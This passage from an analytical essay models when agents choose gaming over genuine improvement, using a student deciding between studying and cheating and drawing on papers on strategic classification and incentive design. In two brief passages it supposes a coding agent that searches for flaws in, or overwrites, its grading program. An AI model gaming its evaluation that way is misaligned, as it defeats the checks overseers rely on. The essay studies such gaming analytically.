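This cost is convex, since the eighth hour is more tiring than the first. But the eighth hour is equally tiring whether the student spends it studying or cheating. At *a* = 3, an hour of studying yields 0.75 points and an hour of cheating yields 0.56, so he should spend every hour studying, however tired he is. At *a* = 5, an hour of studying yields 1.25 points and an hour of cheating yields 1.56, so he should spend every hour cheating. The activities are perfect substitutes, so he switches at *a* = 4, just as he would with linear costs.

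In the halfway test at *a* = 4, one studied point, one copied point, and half of each all have a cost of ½. The cost function curves as the student does more in total, but it is flat along the line between the two tied plans, so it is not strictly convex.

Convexity does limit how much the student does, whereas without it he would want either no points or as many as he could get. His score therefore doesn't jump at the ability where he stops studying altogether, but only begins to rise faster. If each point is worth 1 to him, he gains 0.95 points at *a* = 3.9, exactly 1 at *a* = 4 and 1.10 at *a* = 4.1.

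Costs of this kind are common in economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study the case where a worker's costs depend only on his total effort or attention across all his tasks. These costs give him no reason to vary what he does, though diminishing returns to time spent on each task could give him one.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model a worker who has two tasks and a cost of effort of ½(*e*₁ + *λe*₂)². Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are his efforts on the two tasks, and *λ*, which is at least 1, is the cost of the second task relative to the first. The employer measures performance on each task separately and pays for both. She benefits from the worker doing both, but only he knows which is less costly for him. They call it gaming when he uses this knowledge to concentrate on the less costly task. Both tasks are real work, so treating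 one as studying and the other as cheating is a reinterpretation, but the mathematics of the worker's choice is the same.

If the employer pays the same rate for both tasks, the worker does only the one with the lower marginal cost whenever *λ* is above 1. To get him to do both, she has to pay for them in the same ratio as their marginal costs, which economists call the equal compensation principle. Even then he is indifferent between ways of dividing his effort, so Ederer and colleagues have to assume that he chooses the balance she prefers. An examiner who sees only a total mark cannot adjust the ratio, because a copied point counts the same as an earned one. Her students mix only if *r* is exactly 1.

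Separate measures do not solve the problem either if the employer doesn't know which task each worker finds easier. Suppose half the workers find task 1 easier and half find task 2 easier. A contract that persuades the first group to do both tasks must pay extra for task 2. That contract is even more attractive to the second group, who can take the higher rate and do only task 2. The paper proves that no menu of published contracts with fixed rates gets both groups to do both tasks, even if the menu includes a contract meant for each group.

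Asking what the agent is running out of helps show which kind of convexity applies. Studying and cheating usually draw on the same time, energy and attention, so using these up makes both harder. Other limits affect only one activity, and these are the ones that lead to a mix. For example, a student may have already learned the easy topics, or copied from the only classmate who would let him.

### Activities that partly compete

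Most real cases probably lie between separate and shared costs. A student who spends an evening copying answers is somewhat more tired when he sits down to study, but he hasn't used up any of the easy topics. The following cost function covers the whole range:

*C* = ½c_I*i*² + ½c_G*g*² + *θ*√(c_Ic_G)*ig*

The last term makes each activity more costly when the student does more of the other, and *θ* sets the strength of this effect. When *θ* = 0, the costs are separate, and the function gives the same shares as the squared costs above. When *θ* = 1, the function becomes ½(√c_I*i* + √c_G*g*)², which depends only on a weighted total, so the activities are perfect substitutes. For any value in between, the function is strictly convex, so a student whose reward per point is constant has a single best plan.

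Consider a student who gains all his points by studying. His next studied point has a marginal cost of c_I*i*. A first small amount of cheating has a marginal cost of *θ*√(c_Ic_G)*i*, because of the effort he has already put in. He starts to cheat when the second figure falls below the first, which happens when *r* falls below 1/*θ*². By the same reasoning, a student who only cheats has no reason to study when *r* is below *θ*². He uses both activities only when

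*θ*² < *r* < 1/*θ*²

In the running example, *r* = 4/*a*. With *θ* = 0.5, the student mixes the two activities when *a* is between 1 and 16. With *θ* = 0.9, he mixes them only when *a* is between 3.24 and 4.94. Setting the two marginal costs equal within the mixing range gives the shares in the table.

| *θ* | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 4 | *a* = 8 | *a* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
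| 0.5 | 0% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | any | 100% | 100% |

At the crossing, the gaming share rises with the logarithm of ability at a rate of (*t* − *s*)/(4(1 − *θ*)). This has the same form as the earlier slope, with 1 − *θ* in place of *p* − 1, so *θ* = 0.9 and *p* = 1.1 give equally steep changes there. Away from the crossing, low curvature leaves a small amount of gaming at every ability, whereas overlapping costs leave none below the onset. Searching for rare instances of gaming in weak agents could therefore give some warning in the first case but not in the second.

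Ederer and colleagues use an equivalent function when they relax their assumption of perfect substitutes. Their worker ignores the more costly task whenever *sλ* is at least 1. Their *s* corresponds to *θ* and their *λ*² to *r*, so this is the same condition as *r* ≥ 1/*θ*². With *s* = 0.9, the worker ignores the more costly task if *λ* is above about 1.11. Small differences in cost can therefore produce complete specialisation even when the activities are not perfect substitutes.

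Studying and cheating might also help each other, which would make *θ* negative. For example, a student who knows some of the material can tell which of his neighbour's answers are worth copying. He then does some of both at every ability, and the gaming share changes more slowly as ability rises. With *θ* = −0.5, the share rises from 29 per cent at *a* = 1 to 39 per cent at *a* = 2.

### When the agent does not know what will count

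So far the student has known exactly what each activity will add to his mark. If he is unsure, he may mix the two to reduce his risk, even when his costs are linear, just as investors hold shares in more than one company.

Efthymiou and colleagues show this with an agent who wants to pass with at least a given probability. Suppose a student needs ten more points and wants a 90 per cent chance of getting them. He believes an hour of revising or copying answers yields one point on average, but the topics he revises may not come up and the answers he copies may be wrong. Each activity's yield has a standard deviation of 0.3 points per hour, and the two yields are independent.

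To be 90 per cent sure of gaining ten points, he needs an average gain that exceeds ten by 1.28 standard deviations. If he spends *h* hours on one activity, the average gain is *h* and the standard deviation is 0.3*h*, so he needs *h* − 0.38*h* = 10, or about 16.2 hours. If he divides the hours equally between the two activities, some of the uncertainty cancels out and the standard deviation falls to 0.21*h*, so he needs only about 13.7 hours.

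Their proof uses two identical activities, but the reasoning extends to activities with different costs. If a student has put all his effort into studying, a little cheating adds almost nothing to his overall uncertainty, so it is worth its full average yield. More studying adds to a risk he already bears, which reduces the value of an extra studied point to 0.62. He will therefore start to cheat even if a copied point costs up to 1.62 times as much as a studied one. In the running example, he starts to cheat at about *a* = 2.5 and stops studying at about *a* = 6.5. The gaming share is 29 per cent at *a* = 3 and 66 per cent at *a* = 5. With uncertainty, cheating starts at a threshold and then grows gradually instead of replacing studying all at once, even though both costs are still linear.

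The effect depends on what the student is uncertain about. If he doesn't know how strictly the examiner will mark, and strict marking takes the same proportion off earned and copied points, combining the two doesn't protect him, so he goes back to using only the one that takes less effort. He also has reason to combine them only if he wants better than an even chance of passing because, according to the paper, an agent who is content with a 50 per cent chance can ignore the uncertainty and decide on the averages.

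Uncertainty does not necessarily favour improvement either. In the medical case study, greater uncertainty about the doctor's scoring rule shifted effort away from healthy habits and towards treating individual conditions. A better diet affects diabetes, cholesterol, blood pressure and weight, so a patient who is unsure how the doctor weighs all four is especially unsure how dieting will change his score. With equal and independent uncertainty about each weight, the variance of diet's effect on the score is nearly three times that of treating one condition directly. Real improvement often affects many measures at once, so an evaluator who is vague about how all of them count may discourage it.

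An evaluator can also create uncertainty on purpose. Ederer and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would have to learn the whole syllabus if they could not predict which part would be tested. In Ederer and colleagues' version, the employer announces two pay schedules, each of which pays more for a different task, and tosses a coin to choose between them after the worker has decided how much effort to put into each task. A risk-averse worker does some of both tasks to avoid having done only the one that pays badly.

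The worker's cost still depends only on total weighted effort, so he would specialise if the weights were published. When *λ* rises slightly above 1, the ratio of his efforts under equal published weights jumps from 1 to infinity. Under the coin toss, the ratio rises continuously from 1 because the uncertainty removes the tie between the two activities.

In the running example, suppose the coin decides whether copied points or earned points count, at a value of 1 each. The student's cost is half the square of his total hours, as before. His risk-aversion coefficient is 4, which means he values a coin toss that pays 1 or nothing the same as a certain payment of 0.17. The paper's equations imply that the points he earns exceed the points he copies by ln(*r*)/4. The table compares this scheme with one that openly values copied and earned points at 0.5 each.

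| Ability *a* | Gaming share, published weights | Gaming share, coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | any | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 53% |
| 8 | 100% | 52% |
| 16 | 100% | 51% |

Under the coin toss, cheating begins at about *a* = 2.4, but copied points never make up much more than half of the total. At *a* = 16, they exceed the earned points by only 0.35, out of a total of about 21. This depends largely on the paper's assumption that a student's aversion to a gamble of a given size doesn't fall as their score rises. If students with high scores cared less about such gambles, the most able would get a larger share of their points by cheating.

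In an actual exam, studying would usually count whatever the result of the coin toss. Suppose earned points always count and copied points count only half the time, perhaps because the examiner sometimes replaces the take-home paper with a supervised one. A copied point is then worth half as much on average, so the threshold ability rises from 4 to 8. The same risk-averse student starts cheating only at that threshold, and his gaming share stays below 2 per cent. A student who cares only about his average reward still switches completely, but now at *a* = 8, so hiding the rule affects him the same way as publishing its average.

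Opacity also means the employer has to compensate the worker for extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published contract is better for her than an opaque one if she already knows which task he finds easier, if he is not risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if balanced effort is worth too little to her.

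## Step three: look for fixed costs, pass marks and either-or choices

Before a student can copy anything, he may have to find a classmate with the answers or work out how to get a phone past the invigilator. That effort is a fixed cost because it is the same whether he copies one answer or twenty. A fixed cost can make behaviour switch sharply even where curved costs would otherwise produce a gradual mix. So can a reward that comes all at once, as with a pass mark, or an activity that must be done entirely or not at all.

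### The cost of getting started

Suppose every point is worth 4 to the student and each activity has its own squared cost, ½(4/*a*)*i*² for studying and ½(16/*a*²)*g*² for cheating. He does each until its marginal cost reaches 4, which gives him *i* = *a* points from studying and *g* = *a*²/4 from cheating. His gaming share is *a*/(*a* + 4), the same gradual mix as in step two.

Now suppose he also incurs a set-up cost of 1 if he cheats at all. Before that cost, the best amount of cheating brings a reward of *a*² for an effort of *a*²/2, leaving a surplus of *a*²/2. This surplus exceeds the set-up cost once *a* passes √2, or about 1.41. At that ability he goes from copying nothing to copying half a point, while his studying stays at 1.41 points. The gaming share jumps from zero to 26 per cent, although the unit costs do not cross until *a* = 4.

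The jump occurs at *a* = 1.41 because copying half a point there leaves the student exactly as well off as copying none. Copying a quarter of a point leaves him 0.25 worse off, because he bears the whole set-up cost for little gain. Above 1.41, his gaming share is the same as it would be without the set-up cost, because once he has started copying, one more answer doesn't add to that cost.

With a squared cost, effort uses up half of the reward from the best amount of cheating. The other half must cover the set-up cost, so the smallest amount worth copying is twice the set-up cost divided by the reward per point.

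| Set-up cost | Ability at which gaming begins | Points copied there | Gaming share there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 26% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 32 | 8 | 16 | 67% |

A set-up cost of 0.02 produces a jump too small for any examiner to notice. Raising it to 32 produces something close to a switch, even with curved costs and the same crossing point.

An evaluator who can change both kinds of cost therefore has two separate controls. *Optimal Selection of Transaction Costs in a Dynamic Principal-Agent Problem* (2018), which is not about gaming, derives the fixed and proportional costs needed to shift an agent's threshold for acting and the size of his action by chosen amounts. In the student's case, raising the set-up cost changes only who cheats, while raising the unit cost also changes how much the remaining cheats copy.

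If ability also lowers the set-up cost, the jump comes at a lower ability and is slightly smaller. With a set-up cost of 1/*a*, cheating begins at *a* = 1.26 with a share of 24 per cent. With 1/*a*², it begins at *a* = 1.19 with a share of 23 per cent.

### Telling a jump from a slow start

As step two showed, weak students may also not cheat even without a set-up cost, if copying the first answer takes real effort. Let the cost of copying *g* points be (16/*a*²)(*g* + ½*g*²). The first small amount of copying costs 16/*a*² per point, which is more than the reward of 4 per point when *a* is below 2. Above *a* = 2, the student copies *a*²/4 − 1 points, an amount that grows from zero as ability rises.

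| Ability *a* | Gaming share, set-up cost of 1 | Gaming share, costly first point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 0% |
| 2.1 | 34% | 5% |
| 3 | 43% | 29% |
| 8 | 67% | 65% |

The two columns nearly agree for strong students and agree completely for the weakest, so an examiner needs data from near the onset of copying to tell them apart. She should look at the smallest amounts copied. With the set-up cost, students who copy at all copy at least half a point, while with the costly first point, some copy a tenth of a point or less.

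Her methods have to catch such small amounts. If they miss anything under half a point, the gradual case will look like a jump at *a* = 2.45, where the student first copies that much.

### Set-up costs when only the cheaper activity is used

With linear costs, the student does the whole job with whichever activity has the lower total cost, so he still switches when there is a set-up cost. The set-up cost changes the point at which he switches, and it can make him switch back.

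Suppose he needs ten points. Studying for them costs 40/*a*, and copying them costs 160/*a*² plus the set-up cost of 1. Copying is cheaper when

*a*² − 40*a* + 160 < 0

which holds between about *a* = 4.5 and *a* = 35.5. At the crossing point, *a* = 4, copying saves no effort, so there is nothing to pay the set-up cost with. The saving grows to 2.5 at *a* = 8 and then shrinks, because both kinds of work become easy. A student with an ability of 40 can earn the ten points honestly for 1. Copying them would cost him only 0.1 in effort, but he would still have to pay 1 to get started.

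The set-up cost per point acts like the floor under the cost of gaming in step one, except that it depends on how many points are gained.

| Points needed | Abilities at which gaming is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | none |
| 5 | 5.5 to 14.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 to 35.5 |
| 20 | 4.2 to 75.8 |
| 100 | 4.04 to 396 |

A reusable trick has the same effect as a bigger job. If the student learns it once and can use it in ten exams of ten points each, he should compare costs over a hundred points (assuming he would have to study afresh for each exam). The point at which he returns to honest work then moves from *a* = 35.5 to *a* = 396.

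It disappears if students' jobs grow in proportion to their ability. If a student needs 2*a* points, studying costs 8 whatever his ability and copying costs 32/*a* + 1, so copying costs less for everyone above *a* = 4.6.

A set-up cost that falls with ability can also remove the return to improvement. If the set-up cost is 1/*a*, gaming is cheaper for everyone above *a* = 4.1, because the set-up cost falls as fast as the cost of studying. If it falls only with the square root of ability, the return still happens, but only at about *a* = 1,590. For a coding agent, the set-up cost might be the work of finding a flaw in the grading program. Greater skill probably speeds up that search a good deal, so the return to improvement could easily disappear.

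### Pass marks

With a pass mark, the reward jumps instead of the cost. Suppose the student gets a prize for gaining ten points and nothing for gaining nine. With linear costs, he chooses the less costly way to gain ten points, as long as it costs no more than the prize is worth.

With a prize of 20, a student with ability below *a* = 2 makes no effort, because studying would cost him more than 20 and cheating more than 40. Between 2 and 4 he studies, and above 4 he cheats. With a prize of 5, studying isn't worthwhile until *a* = 8, where its cost, 40/*a*, falls to 5. Cheating becomes worthwhile earlier, at *a* = 5.66, where its cost, 160/*a*², falls to 5. Students below 5.66 therefore do nothing, those above it copy all ten points, and none study.

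The difference lies in what the prize will buy at the crossing. At *a* = 4, a point costs 1 by either method, so ten points cost 10. Every student below 4 faces a higher cost than that. If the prize is less than 10, none of them can afford to pass, and everyone who can afford it is in the range where cheating is cheaper. If the prize is more than 10, some students just below 4 can afford to pass, and for them studying is cheaper. So improvement appears only if

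prize ÷ pass mark ≥ the common unit cost at the crossing

When the two sides are equal, the only candidate is the student at the crossing, who is indifferent between the two methods. The condition assumes that the cost of gaming falls relative to that of improving as ability rises, as in the running example.

| Prize for ten points | No effort below | Studies | Cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 to 4 | above 4 |
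| 20 | 2 | 2 to 4 | above 4 |
| 10 | 4 | at 4 only | above 4 |
| 5 | 5.66 | never | above 5.66 |
| 2.5 | 8 | never | above 8 |

A larger prize leads more low-ability students to study honestly, but once the prize exceeds 10, raising it further doesn't change who cheats. Lowering the pass mark has the same effect, because only the ratio of prize to pass mark matters. If the prize is small, an examiner who tests students with ability up to 5 will see neither cheating nor studying, so she can't judge their honesty from the test.

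The pass mark here means the distance a student still has to cover, which depends on where he starts. A student only three points short can study for a prize of 5 once *a* reaches 2.4, since 12/*a* is then 5. Students just below the mark may therefore study for the same exam on which those who start far behind only cheat.

Published models contain the same limit on how far an agent will go for a prize, but they don't link it to ability. In *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025), acceptance is worth 1 and manipulation costs *c* per unit, so an agent closes the gap to the threshold only if that gap is at most 1/*c*. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* has a similar limit for agents who can improve: each moves along the most cost-effective feature, and only as far as the value of acceptance justifies. If unit costs fall as ability rises, this limit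 determines the level of ability at which people start to act.

A set-up cost for cheating makes it somewhat easier to get students to study. With a set-up cost of 1, students do not switch to cheating until *a* = 4.5, where studying for ten points costs about 8.9, so a prize of 9 gets some students to study, where it previously took 10. With a prize of 5, students do nothing up to *a* = 6.3 and cheat from there up to 35.5, and only the most able students, above 35.5, study.

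### A pass mark with curved costs

With separate squared costs, the pass mark makes total effort jump, but the mix still changes gradually. The lowest-cost way to gain ten points still has a gaming share of *a*/(*a* + 4), and its total cost is 800/(*a*² + 4*a*). This example uses a prize of 100 because squared costs make the total high for ten points. The student does nothing until *a* reaches 1.46, then gains all ten points at once, 27 per cent of them by copying. As *a* rises further, his score stays at ten, but the share he copies rises to 50 per cent at *a* = 4 and 67 per cent at *a* = 8. With a prize of 20, the formula for the share is the same, but he does nothing until *a* reaches 4.63, where he copies 54 per cent.

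An examiner who plots copied points against ability will see a jump from zero to 2.7, and may conclude that students switch to cheating at that ability level. If she instead plots the gaming share among those who pass, she will see a smooth curve.

The smoothness also holds for every curvature above 1 in the model of Efthymiou and colleagues, because agents divide their effort in the same proportions however far they are below the pass mark. If the prize has limited value, an agent may choose to stay put, but this affects only whether he makes the effort, not how he divides it.

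Curvature also affects how much a fall in cost widens the gap people will close to reach the pass mark. In *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025), agents can only game, and they receive a prize of 1 if they reach the mark. Closing a gap costs *γ* times its square, so each agent closes the whole gap if it is no wider than √(1/*γ*) and otherwise does nothing. Cutting *γ* to a quarter doubles this maximum gap, whereas with a linear cost the same cut would quadruple it.

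### When marking is imprecise

The random error in real marking usually does not smooth out the jump. Suppose the examiner's errors have a standard deviation of one point, and the student still needs ten points for a prize of 20. A student who has gained only five points has practically no chance of passing, and a sixth point barely helps. Each further point up to the mark adds more to his chances than the one before. If every point has the same cost, stopping partway to the mark is never his best choice.

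He now starts making an effort at *a* = 2.45 instead of 2, and goes from none to 11.8 points, because he wants a margin for bad luck. Imprecision also raises the prize at which improvement first appears, from 10 to about 12.2. Below that, students who would have to study give up, and the first to make any effort are again those who find cheating easier.

*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) analyses an approval decision of this kind in which effort *e* costs *e*/*θ*, with *θ* higher for abler applicants. Effort affects only the signal, so it all counts as gaming here. When the signal is precise enough, there are two equilibria. In one, nobody makes any effort and the evaluator rejects everyone. In the other, applicants above an ability cut-off make enough effort to exceed the approval standard, and the rest make none.

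The jump leads to their main result, that making an already precise test more precise lowers the quality of the evaluator's decisions. Applicants who make no effort are already almost certain to fail, and those who make the effort are almost certain to pass, so extra precision hardly improves the sorting of either group. But it makes effort more likely to lead to a pass, so some unqualified applicants just below the cut-off go from no effort to enough effort to pass. Si and Zhou find no such effect in an example where the reward rises linearly with the applicant's reputation. The effect also disappears if the evaluator can commit to a standard in advance, because she can set one high enough that extra precision attracts only qualified applicants.

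### Choosing one action or the other

Some activities are all-or-nothing. A student either writes an essay or buys one, and a coding agent that overwrites its grading program gains nothing from also writing part of a working solution.

Having to choose one method for the whole task can turn a gradual mix into a sharp switch. With the squared costs above, a student who must gain all ten points by one method faces a cost of 200/*a* to study or 800/*a*² to copy, and switches from studying to copying at *a* = 4. If the two costs have different curvature, the switching point also depends on the size of the task. With costs of 4*i*²/*a* for studying and 16*g*/*a*² for copying, he switches at *a* = 4 on a one-point task but at *a* = 0.4 on a ten-point task, because each extra point gained by studying adds more cost than the one before, while each point gained by copying adds the same amount.

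In these examples both methods are sure to work. Ahmadi and colleagues make the same assumption in their discrete model, where students choose the easiest of the school's graduation tracks, so the decision depends only on which action costs less. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh add uncertainty. Each person does nothing, manipulates or improves. Manipulating and improving each have a fixed cost and raise the score by a random amount, called a boost. Acceptance is worth 1, so for someone below the threshold the payoff from acting is the chance of passing minus the cost.

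Suppose manipulation adds 0 to 40 points and improvement adds 20 to 50, with every amount in each range equally likely. Manipulation costs 0.1. The table shows how the choice depends on the cost of improvement and on how far the student is below the threshold.

| Cost of improvement | Manipulates if short by | Improves if short by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | up to 8 points | 8 to 41 points |
| 0.50 | up to 16, or 32 to 36 | 16 to 32 points |
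| 0.65 | up to 36 points | never |

Students close to the threshold manipulate in every row. In the first two rows, those further back improve because improvement is more likely to succeed. In the middle row, however, students 32 to 36 points short also manipulate. Improvement is still more likely to succeed for them, but its advantage is smaller than its extra cost. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh derive these three patterns for low, moderate and high improvement costs.

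They suggest a parallel between the students near the threshold and reports that students who cheat tend to have higher grades. They cite a web page of cheating statistics for this, which is weak support.

People are indifferent between gaming and improving when the extra chance of passing that improvement gives them equals its extra cost. In the middle row, improvement costs 0.4 more than gaming and raises the chance of passing by 0.4 more for students who are 16 or 32 points short, so those students are indifferent. The choice therefore depends on the difference between the two costs, whereas in the earlier models it depended on their ratio.

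This changes what happens when both costs fall. If both halve, from 0.10 and 0.50 to 0.05 and 0.25, the ratio stays the same, but the difference shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. Students up to 8 points short now manipulate, and everyone from 8 to 42.5 points short improves. With separate squared costs, the same proportional fall would not change the gaming share. If both costs instead fall by 0.05, to 0.05 and 0.45, the indifference points stay at 16 and 32, even though the cost of manipulation has fallen relative to that of improvement. The only change is that a few more students at the far end find a gamble worthwhile.

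Alhanouti and Naghizadeh do not vary ability, but their rule leads to a surprising result when ability lowers costs as in the running example. Let manipulation cost 0.2/*a*² and improvement cost 0.8/*a*, with the same boosts as before.

| Ability *a* | Cost of manipulation | Cost of improvement | Manipulates if short by | Improves if short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | up to 32 | never |
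| 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | up to 14 | 14 to 38 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.20 | up to 7.5 | 7.5 to 44 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.10 | up to 3.9 | 3.9 to 47 |

Students switch from manipulation to improvement as ability rises, even though the cost of manipulation falls from a quarter of the cost of improvement at *a* = 1 to one thirty-second at *a* = 8. A student 20 points short switches at *a* = 1.29, whereas the student in the linear model switches from improvement to manipulation. As both costs approach zero, the difference between them becomes too small to matter, so the student picks the action more likely to succeed.

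The result assumes that the boosts stay fixed as ability changes, but a more able student may also manipulate more effectively. If his manipulation added 20 to 50 points, as improvement does, he would have no reason to improve and would always choose the action with the lower cost. Predicting even the direction of the change in an either-or choice therefore requires knowing both how fast each cost falls with ability and how ability affects the chance that each action works.

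Alhanouti and Naghizadeh base the boosts in their simulations on evidence about credit scores. They report typical gains of 45 to 85 points from genuine improvement, such as paying on time, and 7 to 45 points from manipulation, such as renting a place on someone else's credit account. They set the cost of improvement at 0.3 and the cost of manipulation at 0.2. With these figures, anyone up to 45 points short is certain to pass by improving, and so manipulates only if the chance that manipulation fails is below 0.1. If all boosts in the range are equally likely (the simulations use bell-shaped distributions), only people less than 10.8 points short manipulate. Halving both costs reduces that distance to 8.9 points.

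These boosts may be too large. The simulations set them at 0.45 to 0.85 and 0.07 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on an ordinary credit score, which runs from 300 to 850, a gain of 45 to 85 points is only 8 to 15 per cent of the range. Smaller boosts would leave more people too far from the threshold for either action to help.

### The shape of the penalty

Punishment can be modelled as a set-up cost, a higher unit cost or extra curvature, depending on how the penalty grows with the amount of gaming.

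A flat penalty is the same however much the student has copied. If he has a 5 per cent chance of being caught and the penalty is 20, the expected penalty is 1. This has the same effect as a set-up cost of 1. It deters small amounts of cheating, but once a student has decided to cheat, it gives him no reason to cheat less. However, he incurs a set-up cost only once for a trick he can reuse, whereas he risks the penalty every time he cheats.

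A penalty that rises at an increasing rate has the opposite effect. We can compare three penalties for the student with linear costs who needs ten points. Each equals 1 if he copies all ten: a flat 1, 0.1 per copied point, and 0.01 times the square of the number of copied points.

| Ability *a* | Gaming share, flat | Gaming share, per point | Gaming share, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0% | 0% | 23% |
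| 5 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 19% |

The squared penalty replaces both switches with gradual changes, because each further copied point adds more to the penalty than the last. But it barely discourages the first copied point, so cheating starts at *a* = 4, as it would with no penalty, and some remains at every higher ability.

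The flat and per-point penalties give identical results only because the student needs exactly ten points. If he needed five, he would cheat only at abilities between 5.5 and 14.5 under the flat penalty, but still between 4.5 and 35.5 under the per-point penalty.

Some penalties rise by less with each additional act of cheating. Suppose an examiner has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each copied point and imposes a single fine of 2.5 if they notice any. The expected fine is 0.125 for the first copied point and about 1.0 for all ten, but the tenth point adds only 0.08, because the examiner may well have caught the student already. Copying five points therefore carries more than half the expected fine for copying ten. This pushes a student with linear costs further towards copying everything or nothing. This combination is probably common, since many institutions impose one sanction for misconduct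 however many instances they find.

Audits give an evaluator more control over the shape of the costs. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the chance of an audit depends on what an agent reports, and the penalty depends on both the report and the truth. In the exam example, the examiner could audit high marks more often. That would discourage students from cheating their way to a high mark, but it would not make them mix studying and cheating, because two students with a mark of 10 face the same chance of an audit whether they copied one point or all ten. The examiner can add curvature at a given mark only by making the penalty rise faster and faster as the gap between the mark and the student's true quality grows.

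A deterrent can also multiply the whole cost of gaming. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) gives each agent a "gaming deterrence parameter" that does this, to identify the agents most willing to game, such as insurance plans that exaggerate diagnoses to get higher payments. Doubling the cost of gaming in the running example moves the crossing from *a* = 4 to *a* = 8, but doesn't affect whether the change there is sharp or gradual. If the multiplier rises in proportion to ability, perhaps because abler people have more to lose, the cost of gaming becomes 16/*a* and the crossing disappears.

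The paper assumes that all agents share the same underlying costs and rewards, so that differences in gaming reflect differences in deterrence. If ability lowers the cost of gaming, an agent may game a lot because it is better at gaming than the others, even if it is no more willing, and the method would still give it a low deterrence parameter.

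## When improvement pays more than once

So far, we have compared the effort per point on a single mark. But an hour spent learning the material may help a student in the test, in the homework and in next term's exam, while an hour spent getting the test answers helps only in the test. For such a student, the crossing point from step one predicts cheating too early.

### Several measures at once

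Kleinberg and Raghavan give the student a fixed amount of effort to divide among several activities. Each hour of an activity adds a constant number of units, its conversion rate, to one or more measures. A concave function turns each measure's total units into a mark, so marks may get harder to gain towards the top. The teacher sees only the marks and announces how they combine into a grade. The student then divides his hours to get the highest grade he can.

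Their classroom example has two marks, one for a test and one for homework. Studying raises both. Cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and looking up homework answers online raises only the homework mark. Suppose each hour of studying adds 2 points to both marks, while each hour of either kind of cheating adds 3 points to one mark. Cheating raises either mark faster than studying does. But if both marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating adds only 3, so the student studies.

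To see how far this can go, suppose the student gives up an hour of studying and makes up for it by cheating. He needs 40 minutes to restore his test mark and 40 to restore his homework mark, so he loses time. If studying added only 1 unit to each measure, he would need 20 minutes for each and have 20 left over to raise his marks further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the teacher can find weights that make the student spend all his time studying exactly when

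(studying rate ÷ cheating rate on the test) + (studying rate ÷ cheating rate on the homework) ≥ 1

With rates of 2 and 3 the sum is 4/3, so suitable weights exist, but the teacher still has to choose them. If marks are proportional to units, the test must count for between one third and two thirds of the grade. Otherwise, cheating on the more heavily weighted measure raises the grade more than studying does.

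The same reasoning applies to another of their examples, a review site that ranks restaurants by ratings and number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both numbers, so the site has reason to balance the two measures.

The general version of this test uses what Kleinberg and Raghavan call substitutability, κ. For studying, κ is the fewest hours of effort, spent on any mix of the activities, needed to at least match one hour of studying on every measure. It cannot exceed 1, because an hour of studying is one of the options. With rates of 1 and 3, κ is 2/3. With rates of 2 and 3, matching that hour by cheating would take 4/3 hours, so κ is 1.

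If κ is below 1, the student won't study under any rule that rewards higher marks. A bonus for high marks on both measures wouldn't help, because he can get the same marks by cheating and use the time he saves to raise them. If κ is 1, some set of weights makes him only study. So if no weights work, a more complicated rule won't work either.

Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which rules work when the only outcomes are pass and fail. The negative half of their result still applies to the running example when there is a pass mark, because effort has a cost in that example, and a student who can get the same marks with less effort will do so.

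### What a larger budget changes

κ doesn't depend on the student's budget or on the curve that turns units into marks. So if ability only meant having more hours to spend, greater ability would never put a student beyond the reach of every rule.

Diminishing returns within a measure don't make the student mix two activities that raise only that measure. If the top marks in a test are hard to gain, they are equally hard to gain by studying and by copying, because returns diminish with the combined total from both. The student uses whichever activity adds marks faster, as he did when all his effort drew on the same energy.

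Diminishing returns can produce a mix across measures, though. With the same rates of 2 and 3, suppose the test adds ln(1 + *T*) to the grade and the homework adds *H*/4, where *T* and *H* are the units on each. A student with three hours spends them all studying. After three and a half hours, more studying would raise the test mark so little that copying homework adds more to the grade. He spends any further time copying, so a student with seven hours divides them equally. Gaming can therefore begin as the budget grows, even though the grading rule is fixed and κ is 1 throughout. The teacher could prevent it by giving the homework less weight.

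### How far extra measures move the limit

Kleinberg and Raghavan's results apply to a single agent, or to a group who all have the same conversion rates. If the rates instead depend on ability as in the running example, a unit of effort spent studying yields *a*/4 points on every measure, while a unit spent cheating yields *a*²/16 points on only one. On each measure, the ratio of the studying rate to the cheating rate is *r* = 4/*a*. With *n* measures the ratios add up to 4*n*/*a*, so studying remains possible up to *a* = 4*n*.

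| Ability *a* | *r* on each measure | κ, one measure | κ, two measures | κ, four measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A second measure raises the limit from 4 to 8. At *a* = 6, copying a point takes only two thirds as much effort as studying for one on either measure, yet the student studies if both measures count equally toward the grade. Splitting the grade this way halves what each kind of cheating adds to it without reducing what studying adds.

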